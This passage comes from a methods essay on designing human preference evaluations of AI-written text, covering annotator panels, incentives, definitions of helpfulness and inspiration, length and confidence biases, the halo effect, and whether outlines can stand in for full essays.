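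In a follow-up, the researchers showed annotators cases where they and the model judge disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, along with the model's reasons. In both conditions, annotators insisted on their own answer about 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise, near-experts were more likely to switch to the model's answer, while deep experts usually treated the difference as a matter of opinion. People at the edge of their knowledge may be easier to persuade, which is another reason to collect votes before the panel talks.

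### When a crowd may be enough

Choi and colleagues had a small in-house pool write solutions to the dilemmas, because writing good ones took training and supervision. They used the 61 annotators from Prolific for side-by-side choices between solutions. They argue that choosing is more clearly defined than writing and takes less effort, and report that in a pilot the Prolific annotators were about as reliable as the in-house pool.

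This is a useful but weak counterexample to the idea that small expert panels are always better. The paper describes the pilot in a single sentence and doesn't report its size or any measure of reliability. Two groups can also be equally reliable and still prefer different things. The crowd was also carefully selected, since everyone had at least a bachelor's degree, spoke English as a native language, and had experience with both AI evaluation and pairwise comparison.

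The main study offers better support because a separate group of expert annotators scored the same kinds of solutions against checklists. The crowd preferred the language models' solutions overall, and human-written ones won only 29.3% of comparisons for compromises and 23.7% for solutions that reframed the dilemma. The experts also scored the human-written solutions lowest on all ten quality items. The two groups differed on some details. The crowd considered the compromises by Qwen 3.5 122B the most feasible, while the experts ranked that model third of four on whether a compromise was possible within the limits of the scenario. This comparison is rough because the questions and formats differed. Still, when one source is far better than another, a well-chosen crowd and an expert panel will often prefer the same one.

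### Who is missing

Graduate students are usually young, comfortable with academic writing and used to reading long documents. A panel of them includes no one who left school at 16, and probably no one who is 60 or finds formal English difficult. They may also have forgotten what confuses beginners, which matters if they are judging essay outlines for first-year students.

The groups in the study by Choi and colleagues show how much recruitment affects the ages of annotators. In a separate part of the study, 31 people under supervision chose how to resolve dilemmas, and all were aged 19 to 34. The 61 Prolific annotators were aged 22 to 73, and 34 of them were at least 35. Older annotators may not vote differently, but researchers can only check this if the panel includes them.

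Lay annotators are usually not typical of the public. Both the literary study and the moral dilemma study required theirs to have a college education. In the emotional support study, lay annotators read about other people's problems, and someone in distress may react differently to the same reply. Three people can't represent the whole public anyway, so it is more realistic to choose a narrow audience, recruit from it and name it in the paper.

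### Authors and colleagues as annotators

The people who built a system are often the easiest experts to find. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three of the paper's authors supplied the expert ratings, 1,050 each. Two were senior communications professors, one of whom had led hundreds of workshops on empathy. The third was a junior scholar who had trained with that professor, so the two probably shared some ideas about what good empathy looks like. The median of all three experts' ratings was the standard for judging both models and crowd workers.

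Authors also know what they hope to find. Hiding the systems' names works less well with them and their lab colleagues than with outsiders, because they know their own system's style. A doctoral student may also not feel free to vote against a supervisor's project. Such annotators can affect the result without cheating, since a slight preference in close cases is enough. If loyalty had led each of the three annotators in the running example to choose A instead of B in three close pairs, it would account for nine of A's 54 votes. Without it, the result would have been 45 to 45.

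Annotators may have a stake in the result even if they are not authors. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the experts who scored solutions against the quality checklists came from the pool that had written the human solutions. The human solutions still finished last, and this result is more convincing because any loyalty the experts felt would have favored them. In the study by Si and colleagues, 24 of the 79 reviewers had also written ideas, and the five ideas with the best review scores earned a $1,000 bonus. Nobody reviewed their own idea, but reviewers who had entered one had a financial reason to mark down the others. Since reviewers did not know which ideas came from people, doing so would have lowered the scores of the AI's ideas as well.

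If researchers have to use authors or colleagues, they should say so and report those people's votes separately from any outsiders' votes.

### Paying people to agree

Contractor and Reyes paid each annotator $15 to score five essays and offered a chance to win a $10 bonus. They told annotators that their chances would rise if their scores resembled those of others who had scored the same essays. The bonus gives careless people a reason to pay attention, but it also gives careful people a reason to report the score they expect from others instead of the one they believe is right.

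The same incentive would be stronger in a forced choice. Suppose an annotator prefers outline B but thinks a colleague has a 70% chance of choosing A. If the bonus depends on matching that colleague, a vote for A earns it 70% of the time and an honest vote only 30%. If all three annotators reason this way, they will vote for whichever outline looks better by conventional standards, perhaps the longer one, which would most disadvantage an unusual but inspiring outline. The study would then show high agreement, although the annotators might privately disagree.

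In the essay experiment, the damage was probably small because the bonus was modest and the researchers compared average scores between students with and without access to AI. Pressure to give a safe, middling score would more likely shrink a difference between those groups than create one. That pressure is a greater risk in a preference study that treats agreement as evidence of quality.

Flat pay avoids rewarding annotators for guessing what others think. Si and colleagues paid $25 per review and asked for a written reason with every score. Written reasons make careless work easier to spot, as do repeated pairs.

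### Choosing a panel for the claim

To show that one system's legal memos or research reports are more accurate, a study needs annotators trained in the subject. Hwang and colleagues suggest having these experts write the questions, so that they know what a complete answer requires. If the claim is about how much users will like the outputs, the best annotators are the intended users, and specialists' preferences are a poor substitute for theirs. If a paper claims that outputs reach professional literary quality, its annotators need to be professional writers, even if most readers would be happy with less.

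A panel that checks a model judge should come from the group whose judgement the judge is supposed to imitate. To represent general users of research tools, Hwang and colleagues recommend near-experts, because specialists may expect things that most users don't care about. The choice matters even more when votes become training data, since the model will learn the annotators' taste. In the literary study, training on the lay group's votes would have rewarded prose that the MFA-trained writers disliked.

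Some outputs have to satisfy two audiences. Essay outlines for first-year students, for example, should be easy to write from and lead to sound essays. Three first-year students could vote on which outline they would rather use, and three writing teachers on which has the stronger argument. The two sets of votes should stay separate, because adding them together could hide a disagreement between the groups, as it did with the pork tasters in Bradley's example.

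## How are criteria such as helpfulness and inspiration defined?

Even well-chosen annotators may interpret the same question differently. One may take "Which outline is more helpful?" to mean "Which has fewer mistakes?", while another thinks about which would save a student more time. Researchers have published many definitions of helpfulness, but they disagree about whether it includes accuracy and length. Inspiration is harder to define because the word can describe how a text makes someone feel or what it leads them to produce.

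### Helpfulness in annotators' instructions

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task "as concisely and efficiently as possible" and asks for any details it needs. It also redirects ill-informed requests, for example by suggesting another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. Accuracy comes under honesty, so a clear, concise answer that contains a false claim could count as helpful but not honest.

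Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected more than 100,000 votes on helpfulness. They mostly let annotators "interpret these concepts as they see fit", hoping that a variety of opinions would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But annotators were told to choose the more "helpful and honest" response, so accuracy also counted, and they received a page of examples that included warnings about invented websites and statistics. Even so, annotators often preferred responses with links that did not work.

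Leaving "helpful" undefined is harder to justify with a small panel. In the study by Bai and colleagues, annotators wrote the requests themselves, so they knew what they had wanted. Members of a small panel usually judge answers to someone else's prompt and have to guess what its writer wanted. Personal readings of "helpful" are also less likely to cancel out among three people than in a crowd, although even in Bai and colleagues' study, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data at one stage.

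OpenAI's instructions for evaluating its InstructGPT models, published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), require a helpful output to "follow the user's intention, and help the user solve their task". That includes answering the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. Truthfulness and harmlessness are separate criteria. Annotators had to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An answer that did what the user wanted but contained a false statement could therefore win in training and lose in the evaluation. Any study that asks for one overall preference needs to state which criterion takes priority.

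In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) had annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their one-line definition of helpfulness is circular ("How useful and helpful the overall response is"), but the descriptions of the levels are more specific. The top level requires a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", so the rating mainly measures how well a response meets the prompt's intent. Correctness covers both errors and missing information. The verbosity scale runs from succinct to wordy, and neither end is better. These separate ratings were for the training data. To test their finished model, Wang, Dong and colleagues used a single judgement, asking 12 volunteers to rank three models' responses "in the order of helpfulness".

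*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) kept five similar scales but renamed one of them "Helpfulness/Overall" and made it a summary of the response's quality. Annotators also tick boxes for particular faults, such as missing information, an unjustified refusal or a failure to correct a false premise. The instructions vary with the task. Annotators who compare code also consider whether it has enough comments, and those who compare answers in other languages penalise a reply in the wrong language. Varying the instructions is sensible, but "more helpful" therefore does not mean quite the same thing across the dataset.

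*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) defines helpfulness in its annotator instructions as how well an answer "directly and correctly addresses the question", and verbosity as how appropriate its length is. These definitions are clear, but annotators then had to balance both criteria in a single vote, according to the vector (0.7071, 0.7071). Few people would know how to apply this vector, which gives the criteria equal weight, and the vote does not show which one decided it.

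*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines helpfulness in its instructions for a model judge. A helpful answer "correctly responds to the prompt or follows the instructions", and asking for clarification is better than guessing when the prompt is ambiguous. The judge should also ignore writing style. Because of the "or", an answer that gives three sources as requested could count as helpful even if all three are invented.

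Because of these differences, two studies can both report a 60% win rate for helpfulness without having measured the same quality. Suppose one essay outline is well organised but gives the wrong date for a central event, and another is less tidy but accurate. The first could be more helpful under the definition by Askell and colleagues, but annotators would be more likely to choose the second under a definition that requires a correct answer. A paper should print the exact question its annotators saw, as well as the name of the criterion.

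### What "inspiring" can mean

The psychologists Todd Thrash and Andrew Elliot gave an influential account of inspiration in *Inspiration as a Psychological Construct* (2003). In their view, people cannot decide to feel inspired, so something has to evoke the feeling. Inspiration makes them aware of a better possibility they had not seen before and motivates them to bring it about. Thrash and Elliot later distinguished between being inspired *by* something and being inspired *to* do something. For example, a reader can admire a brilliant outline without feeling any urge to write, and may even feel discouraged.

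A vote for "I find this inspiring" can record only admiration. "This gave me an idea I would not have had" is narrower because it describes something that happened while the person was reading or writing. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, asked about this and also measured the ideas in what people wrote.

The 247 people in the final sample each had five minutes to write a short argumentative essay and five minutes to write a short creative one. Some wrote alone, some had help from either Claude or ChatGPT, and some had help from both, each with its own role. Afterwards, they said whether the support had prompted ideas they would not have come up with themselves. People who had help from AI were more likely to say yes.

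To compare the essays' ideas, Kumar and colleagues had a language model extract three to five key points from each essay. They then used software to score how similar the points were across different people's essays on the same prompt, with higher scores meaning more similar. The average was 0.735 for people who wrote alone, 0.748 for those with one assistant and 0.737 for those with two. The increase with one assistant was small but statistically significant.

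People with one assistant were therefore more likely to report new ideas, but as a group they wrote slightly more similar essays. Both can happen because an assistant can give 50 people the same idea, and it can be new to each of them. Inspiration votes cannot measure this similarity, since each annotator reports only on their own thinking. If system B suggested the same surprising angle to every student, it could win every inspiration vote even if the students' essays were nearly identical.

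Self-reports are also weak evidence because people can't observe what they would have thought of without help. An idea that seems to come from an outline might soon have occurred to the reader anyway. Comparing what people produce with help to what a separate group produces without it avoids this problem, but it requires many more people than a small panel has and no longer measures a preference.

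### Creativity, novelty, excitement and interest

In *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982), the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed that a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. In her *consensual assessment technique*, people who know the field rate a set of products using their own sense of creativity instead of a detailed definition. They work separately, see the products in different random orders, and rate them relative to one another instead of against an ideal. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that researchers can check whether the raters distinguish creativity from those qualities.

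The technique appeals to researchers with small panels because it needs only a few experts and no long guidelines. However, the experts' agreement justifies the result, so if they disagree, the researchers have no written definition to use instead. Experts may also agree because they follow the same fashion in their field. The same approach could work for inspiration if the annotators resemble the people the outlines are meant to inspire.

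People also judge creativity by more than the work itself. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier research that identified 26 standards people use, some about novelty and usefulness and others about enjoyment, brand or fashion. In one experiment, 1,195 people each rated the creativity of a product from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some read only a description, while others read the same description plus one sentence about, for example, the product's brand or market position. The extra sentence raised creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average, and by 0.33 points if it was about how fashionable the product was. Ratings rose even though the product was the same, which is another reason to hide the systems' names from a panel that uses its own sense of creativity or inspiration.

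Novelty is narrower than inspiration and depends on what the annotator has already read. An outline can be novel just because its argument is too weak for anyone else to make. Excitement is usually about what an idea might lead to. Interest means that a text holds the reader's attention, which it can do without giving them anything to work on. None of these terms can safely replace "inspiration" in a question to annotators, though each may be a better choice when it is what the researchers want to know about.

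Ratings of general quality do not capture creativity well. Wang, Dong and colleagues calculated correlations between ratings in their own dataset, HelpSteer, and in Open Assistant, an earlier dataset that volunteers had rated. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Correctness had a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness in HelpSteer, while creativity had a correlation of only 0.34 with overall quality in Open Assistant. The datasets contain different tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that asking only about quality would miss much of what makes a text creative.

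### Definitions for the running example

The researchers in the running example could give their three annotators the following instructions.

| | Helpfulness | Inspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The outline would make it easier for a student to write a good answer to this essay question. Errors and missing parts count against it. Extra length counts in its favour only if the student could use it. | The outline gives you an idea for the essay that was not on your own list and that you would want to develop. The idea itself does not have to appear in the outline. |
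| Question | Which outline would you give to a student who has to write this essay tomorrow? | Which outline gave you the new idea you would most like to write about? |
| Tie rule | Choose "tie" if you would not mind which outline the student got. | Choose "tie" if neither outline gave you a new idea, or if you like the new ideas equally. Record which of these it was. |

To judge inspiration, annotators spend two minutes listing their own ideas before they see either outline. After voting, they write down the new idea in a sentence. The list makes the comparison fairer when both outlines suggest the same new idea. Without it, an annotator may credit only the outline they read first, because the idea is no longer new when they reach the second. Two minutes is too short for a complete list, so some ideas counted as new will be ones the annotator would soon have had anyway. The lists also add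 an hour to each annotator's work over 30 essay questions.

The running example is a forced choice, so its annotators cannot use the tie rules as written. They could pick an outline and tick a box for "close call", and the researchers could then report the win rate with and without those votes. Bai and colleagues used a similar method. Annotators who found two responses about equally good chose a button near the middle of the scale, and the researchers left the weakest preferences out of the dataset.

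An annotator can find one output more helpful and the other more inspiring. Suppose two systems each outline an essay on the question "Should cities ban private cars from their centres?" System A's outline has sections on air quality, accidents and local shops, a reply to the objection that some disabled residents need their cars, and a conclusion. System B's outline has only three headings and includes no objections. It presents a parking space as public land and raises the question of how much rent a driver should pay for it.

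All three annotators choose A for helpfulness, because a student could start writing from it straight away and B leaves out half the argument. B wins 2–1 on inspiration. Two annotators choose it because the idea of charging rent was not on their lists and they would like to write about it. The third, who studied urban economics, had already listed that idea but had not thought about disabled residents, so she chooses A.

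If the researchers had asked only which outline was better, the winner would have depended on how much each annotator valued structure and originality. The third annotator's vote for inspiration is not a mistake, because an idea can be new to one reader and familiar to another. Even careful annotators are therefore likely to disagree more about inspiration than about, say, factual errors.

### What ties reveal about a definition

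If annotators choose "tie" much more often for one criterion than for another, they may not know how to apply the criterion with more ties. *Automated Focused Feedback Generation for Scientific Writing Assistance* (Chamoun, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) tested SWIF²T, a system that comments on paragraphs from research papers, against human reviewers, GPT-4 and a planning method called CoVe. Eleven researchers, from doctoral students to associate professors, judged comments on 100 paragraphs. For each paragraph, they compared all six pairs of comments on three criteria, casting 18 votes in about 15 minutes.

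| Criterion | Question on the screen | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | "has the reviewer read the paper well?" | 50.15% |
| Specificity and actionability | How specific is the comment about the problem, and how easy is it to act on? | 31.08% |
| Helpfulness | "does implementing the feedback improve the quality of the submission?" | 30.63% |

Chamoun and colleagues concluded that reading comprehension was the hardest criterion to judge. The question for this criterion is about what the reviewer did before writing, and a two-sentence comment may contain little evidence of that. "Does the comment get anything wrong about the paper?" would have been easier to answer, because annotators could check the comment against the paper. Some of the ties may still have been correct, since annotators had no reason to prefer either reviewer if both had understood the paragraph. Separate options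 for "equally good" and "cannot tell" would show how many ties were of each kind.

Annotators who each have a firm but different idea of "helpful" will rarely choose a tie, so a low tie rate does not prove that a definition works. This study's definition of helpfulness includes the accuracy of the comment's points, but the on-screen question covers only whether following the feedback would improve the paper. The specificity question also combines two qualities, and annotators had to decide for themselves how to vote if one comment was more specific and the other easier to act on.

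In Wang, Jiang and colleagues' comparisons of research proposals, there were 28 ties for excitement, 18 for soundness and 13 for the overall choice. The overall question may have produced the fewest ties because it asked for a concrete decision about which proposal to take forward. The suggested question about which outline to give to a student also asks for a concrete decision.

### Confident writing and missed errors

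Annotators can understand a definition and still vote for other reasons. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) mainly examines this problem. One group of crowdworkers gave AI outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less, so an output could score well despite serious mistakes.

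Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice by giving the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true number of errors. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and they missed more when the writing was assertive. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not a perfect standard, because they knew what the experiment was about.

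Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68 across all outputs. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this does not show that a confident tone caused the higher scores. The experiment on missed errors is stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately changed the tone.

The models date from 2023 and the annotators were crowdworkers, so the effect may differ in size for current models and graduate panels. The problem still exists, since lay annotators in the 2026 study by Chi and colleagues overlooked many cases of models siding with the user. Finding an error takes more work than forming an opinion about a text, and readers have little reason to look for errors when the text is fluent.

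Researchers can reduce the problem by giving annotators time and permission to check facts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues let their annotators use a search engine but not AI tools. For longer texts, one specialist could check every output and give the other annotators a list of errors before the panel votes. Annotators could then consider accuracy without all doing the same research, but they would likely miss any error the specialist missed.

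### Preference for length

Longer answers often win comparisons, partly because they contain more useful information and partly because they look more thorough. Studies usually cannot separate these reasons. In the study by Chamoun and colleagues, the winning system, SWIF²T, also wrote the longest comments, averaging 61 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 58 for CoVe, 52 for GPT-4 and 43 for the human reviewers. When a human and SWIF²T made the same point, annotators often preferred SWIF²T's richer version. Length cannot explain the whole result, though, because the human comments were the shortest and still did better than GPT-4's on all three criteria.

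Wang, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.26 between verbosity and helpfulness, much lower than the correlation between correctness and helpfulness. That is reassuring, but their annotators rated one response at a time, and the responses were short, averaging about 500 characters. An annotator who sees a half-page outline next to a two-page one may react more strongly to the difference in length.

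A simple check is to count the results separately for pairs in which each system wrote the longer output. In the running example, A wins 18 of 30 majorities. Suppose they fall like this:

| | Pairs | A wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's outline is longer | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| B's outline is longer | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 60% |

The longer outline wins 15 + 7 = 22 of the 30 pairs, or 73%. If each system had written the longer outline equally often, and A's win rate in each group had stayed the same, A's overall win rate would have been (75% + 30%) / 2 = 52.5%. Most of A's lead would then come from writing the longer outline more often. The estimate is rough because the second group has only ten pairs, and one different result there would change the estimate by five percentage points.

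This adjustment can also be unfair to A. If A's outlines are longer because they answer objections that B ignores, the extra length is a strength, and adjusting for it removes some of what the study is supposed to measure. The annotators' votes alone cannot show how much of its advantage A deserves.

Researchers can instead match lengths in advance by giving both systems the same word limit or choosing only pairs of similar length. A word limit makes the comparison fairer, but it tests the systems under a constraint that users may not impose. Choosing pairs of similar length keeps the natural outputs but discards some prompts, and the remaining prompts may be unusual. Cutting the longer output short is the worst option because it can remove the conclusion.

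### One impression across all the criteria

People who like a text overall tend to give it credit for everything, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. Hosking and colleagues found a sign of this when they showed annotators some normal answers, each next to one that the same model had written for a different prompt. The mismatched answers were obviously irrelevant, but the mismatch did not make their facts less accurate or their statements contradictory. Annotators nevertheless reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that annotators' first impression of each answer influenced their judgement of every type of error.

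High correlations between criteria may come partly from an annotator's overall impression of a response. The correlation of 0.85 between correctness and helpfulness in the HelpSteer data makes sense, because a wrong answer is rarely useful. But the annotators gave both ratings to the same response, so a good impression could have raised both. In the comparison by Chamoun and colleagues, SWIF²T came first and GPT-4 last on all three criteria. SWIF²T may have been better in every way, but annotators answered the three questions for each pair together, so the results are weaker evidence than three independent tests would be.

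A small study can ask about one criterion at a time. The annotators in the running example could judge all 30 pairs for inspiration, wait a few days, and then judge them again in a new order for helpfulness. Inspiration should come first, because the ideas in an outline are no longer new on a second reading. The second round nearly doubles the reading time, and annotators may still remember which outline they liked. Giving each criterion to different people prevents them from copying their earlier votes, but it requires a second panel and makes it harder to tell differences between criteria from differences between people.

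Neither arrangement fully removes the halo effect. One group of annotators looked only for errors, and a separate group gave the overall scores. The first group still reported extra errors in irrelevant answers, so they had formed an opinion of overall quality without being asked for one.

Requiring written reasons can make annotators connect their vote to the criterion. In Wang, Zeng and colleagues' guidelines, annotators explain each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words without mentioning the other response, then justify their preference in 10 to 50 words. Researchers can use such explanations to spot annotators who were asked to judge inspiration but wrote only about spelling.

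Annotators' stated reasons are less useful as evidence of what caused a vote. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the factors that annotators mentioned. Qualities close to those in the guidelines came up most often, at 90.1%, compared with 5.9% for style and 1.4% for factors such as agreeing with the user. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance on judging substance had worked. It may have, but annotators also knew which reasons the guidelines called for. An annotator who believed a false claim because of its confident tone would probably write that the answer was accurate.

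Researchers can test for a halo effect more directly by changing only one quality. For example, they could put a wrong date into a copy of an outline and show annotators both versions. Annotators should favour the correct version on helpfulness, but their votes on inspiration should be mostly ties, or split about evenly if ties aren't allowed, because both versions suggest the same ideas. If the correct version also wins clearly on inspiration, annotators are probably answering both questions from the same overall opinion.

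## Can an outline stand in for a long essay?

The annotators in the running example compare outlines, but many readers of the result will care about essays. Researchers use outlines instead because they are quicker to read. This works only if people who prefer a system's outline would usually prefer its essay too, and the few relevant studies give mixed results.

A teacher who wants a tool that gives students outlines can use annotators' votes on outlines directly. Using the same votes in a paper to claim that model A writes better essays is a problem.

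### How much time outlines save

Lv and colleagues suggest 10 to 15 minutes for a pair of research reports. This is also realistic for a pair of 1,500-word essays, which take 12.5 minutes to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. With full essays, the panel in the running example would therefore need the 15 to 22.5 hours worked out earlier. Each annotator would have a full day's work, since Lv and colleagues allow at most 30 pairs a day.

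Two 300-word outlines take 2.5 minutes to read. If annotators need another half minute to decide, each spends 1.5 hours and the panel spends 4.5 hours in total.

Shorter texts save less time when the judgement itself is hard. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, asked a computer science professor which of two research ideas was more novel, using only abstracts. Thirty pairs took about five hours, or ten minutes a pair, which is as long as Lv and colleagues suggest for full reports. The professor also had to decide whether the weaker idea was novel at all and justify each answer in writing.

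Judging research proposals instead of finished projects also saved only about 40% of the review time. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on a proposal of roughly 900 to 1,200 words. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a review of the finished project, with a short paper and its code, took 52.5 minutes. A short text can be slow to judge because readers have to work out what it leaves unsaid.

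### Plans and summaries

An outline can be a plan written before the essay or a summary extracted from the finished text, and the two preserve different information about the essay.

| Quality of the essay | Plan written first | Summary extracted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | The intended thesis, which may change during writing | The actual thesis, if the essay makes it clear |
| Coverage and order | Intended topics, some of which the essay may skip | Actual topics, but not how well the essay treats them |
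| Evidence and accuracy | Mostly missing | Some claims, usually without their support |
| Argument | The main steps | The main steps, perhaps with links that the essay lacks |
| Prose | Missing | Missing |

In the earlier example about banning cars from city centres, system A's outline includes a reply to the objection that some disabled residents need their cars. The essay could answer that objection with a workable exemption and evidence from a city that has tried it, or with one dismissive sentence. Annotators would see the same line in the outline either way. A summary of the essay would confirm that it contains a reply, but a good summariser can make a rambling essay look well organised.

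Comparing outlines one system wrote as plans with outlines extracted from another's finished articles is unfair, because any difference may come from how the outlines were made. In *OmniThink*, Xi, Yin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when comparing their article-writing system with three others. OmniThink, STORM and oRAG all plan an article before writing it, but Co-STORM does not, so the researchers extracted its outlines from its finished articles. GPT-4o scored all the outlines on three qualities. Co-STORM's average scores ranged from 3.27 to 3.45, while the others' ranged from 3.92 to 4.02. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that the extraction may explain Co-STORM's lower scores.

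Their article scores support this suspicion. A second model judge scored the articles for relevance, breadth, depth and novelty, for each of four language models used as the writer. Co-STORM's articles beat STORM's in 15 of the 16 comparisons, although its outlines had scored about half a point lower. oRAG's outlines scored almost as well as OmniThink's, but with GPT-4o as the writer, its articles averaged 2.38 out of 5 for relevance and OmniThink's averaged 4.77. No people voted in these comparisons, so they show only that model judges' outline scores can be a poor guide to their article scores.

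Sternlicht and colleagues dealt with a similar mismatch. The abstract of a finished paper usually mentions results, which a newly generated idea cannot have, so they had a model remove the results from the human-written abstracts before anyone compared them with AI-generated ideas. This makes the formats more alike but also removes the evidence that the human ideas worked.

### Studies that compare outlines directly

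The clearest example of people comparing outlines comes from fiction. *Improving Pacing in Long-Form Story Planning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CONCOCT, a system that plans a story by repeatedly expanding the vaguest event in its outline. The paper compares it with a baseline that expands events in a fixed order. Both systems used a 2023 version of ChatGPT. For each of 100 story ideas, annotators saw the two outlines as lists of events and chose the one with more consistent pacing. CONCOCT won 61.5% of the comparisons with short outlines and 65.0% with long ones.

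To check whether the advantage carried over to stories, the researchers had a model write stories from the short outlines, and annotators compared 126 pairs of excerpts of about 1,000 tokens each. CONCOCT won 57.2% on pacing, which was still a statistically significant lead, but its margin over an even split fell from 0.115 on outlines to 0.072 on stories. The number of votes needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so confirming the lead on stories takes about 2.6 times as many votes as on outlines.

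This is encouraging, but the test was favourable to outlines. The model wrote a fixed-length passage for every event, so a story's pacing followed almost mechanically from its outline. Results for interestingness were less consistent. The baseline won 54.2% of comparisons between long outlines, while CONCOCT won 53.7% between story excerpts. Neither lead was statistically significant, and the stories came from the short outlines, so the reversal may be chance. The published percentages also compare systems overall, so they do not show how often the system with the preferred outline also had the preferred story for the same idea.

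Recent work on outlines for academic surveys (long reviews of a research field) often uses no human votes. In *MEOW* (Ma, Shan and colleagues, 2025), a model judge scored outlines out of 50 on five criteria. Outlines from published surveys averaged 37.2, and those from a small model trained for the task averaged 36.8. The researchers also measured the number of changes needed to turn each generated outline into the published one. They did not test whether a better outline led to a better survey.

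An annotator in a hurry who judges only outlines may give too much credit to good headings, because they are easy to notice. DeepSeek-V3 beat the human-written outlines on concise headings, 8.95 to 8.29, but scored only 4.17 against 7.21 for giving important topics enough space.

### Votes on the outline and content of the same text

*SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct figure for how often preferences for outline and content match. Experts who had or were completing a PhD compared surveys written by 11 AI systems on topics from their own fields, and gave separate preferences for outline, content and references.

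| Preferences compared | Same system preferred |
|---|---|
| Outline and content | 69.4% |
| Outline and references | 58.3% |
| Content and references | 55.6% |

Unrelated votes would match about half the time, so the 69.4% agreement between outline and content votes is better than chance, but an outline is still far from a reliable substitute for the essay. Guo and colleagues suspect that headings and section titles influenced the content votes, which would make the figure too high. If experts had judged content on its merits alone, the researchers would expect content votes to match outline votes about as rarely as they matched votes on references. They therefore suggest that future studies hide the structure while people judge content.

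The match between the experts' votes on outline and content has other possible explanations. It may be real, because a system that plans well may also write better sections. The halo effect may also have made the votes more alike.

The short time the experts spent makes it more plausible that headings influenced their judgments. The 22 experts outside computer science made 1,100 comparisons, and Guo and colleagues put the total workload at about 14 hours. That allows at most about 46 seconds per comparison, since the experts also had another task. Published surveys in the dataset average 13,700 words. The briefest system wrote about 9% as much as human authors, or roughly 1,200 words, and even two texts of that length would take ten minutes to read in full. The experts must have skimmed, and people who skim rely on headings. The 69.4% therefore measures how often outline votes match quick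 impressions of content, and careful readers might give a different figure.

Scores from a model judge show how far outline and content can diverge in the same study.

| System | Outline, out of 5 | Content, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SurveyForge | 4.48 | 3.95 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 4.24 | 4.31 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 2.78 | 4.30 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.03 | 4.30 |

A study that used only outlines would rank SurveyForge first and Qwen3-Max far behind, while the content scores put Qwen3-Max ahead. The content scores are less reliable, however, because in computer science the judge's ranking of systems had a correlation of 0.77 with the experts' ranking for outlines but only 0.10 for content.

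### Research ideas before and after the work

The two studies by Si and colleagues are the closest test of whether people can judge finished work from a plan. In the 2024 study, 49 researchers each proposed a project on language models, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed projects on the same topics. All the proposals followed one template, and a model rewrote them in a uniform style. Reviewers who did not know the source scored them from 1 to 10. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas averaged 4.84, and the difference was statistically significant.

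Reviewers' overall scores for ideas correlated much more strongly with excitement (0.85) than with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also agreed with each other less about ideas than they do about finished papers. The researchers split each idea's reviewers into two groups and tested whether one group could tell which ideas the other had put in the top and bottom quarters. It was right 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for conference papers about language models and 50% for guessing.

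For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. They spent an average of 103 hours and could change details of the experiments but not the central method. New reviewers, again unaware of each idea's source, then scored the finished projects.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
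|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria as proposals and lower on all four as finished projects. Their scores also fell significantly more on every criterion. But when Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the final differences was statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the AI's lead disappeared than that it reversed. In most cases, proposal scores correlated only weakly with project scores, so the proposals were also a poor guide to how individual projects would score.

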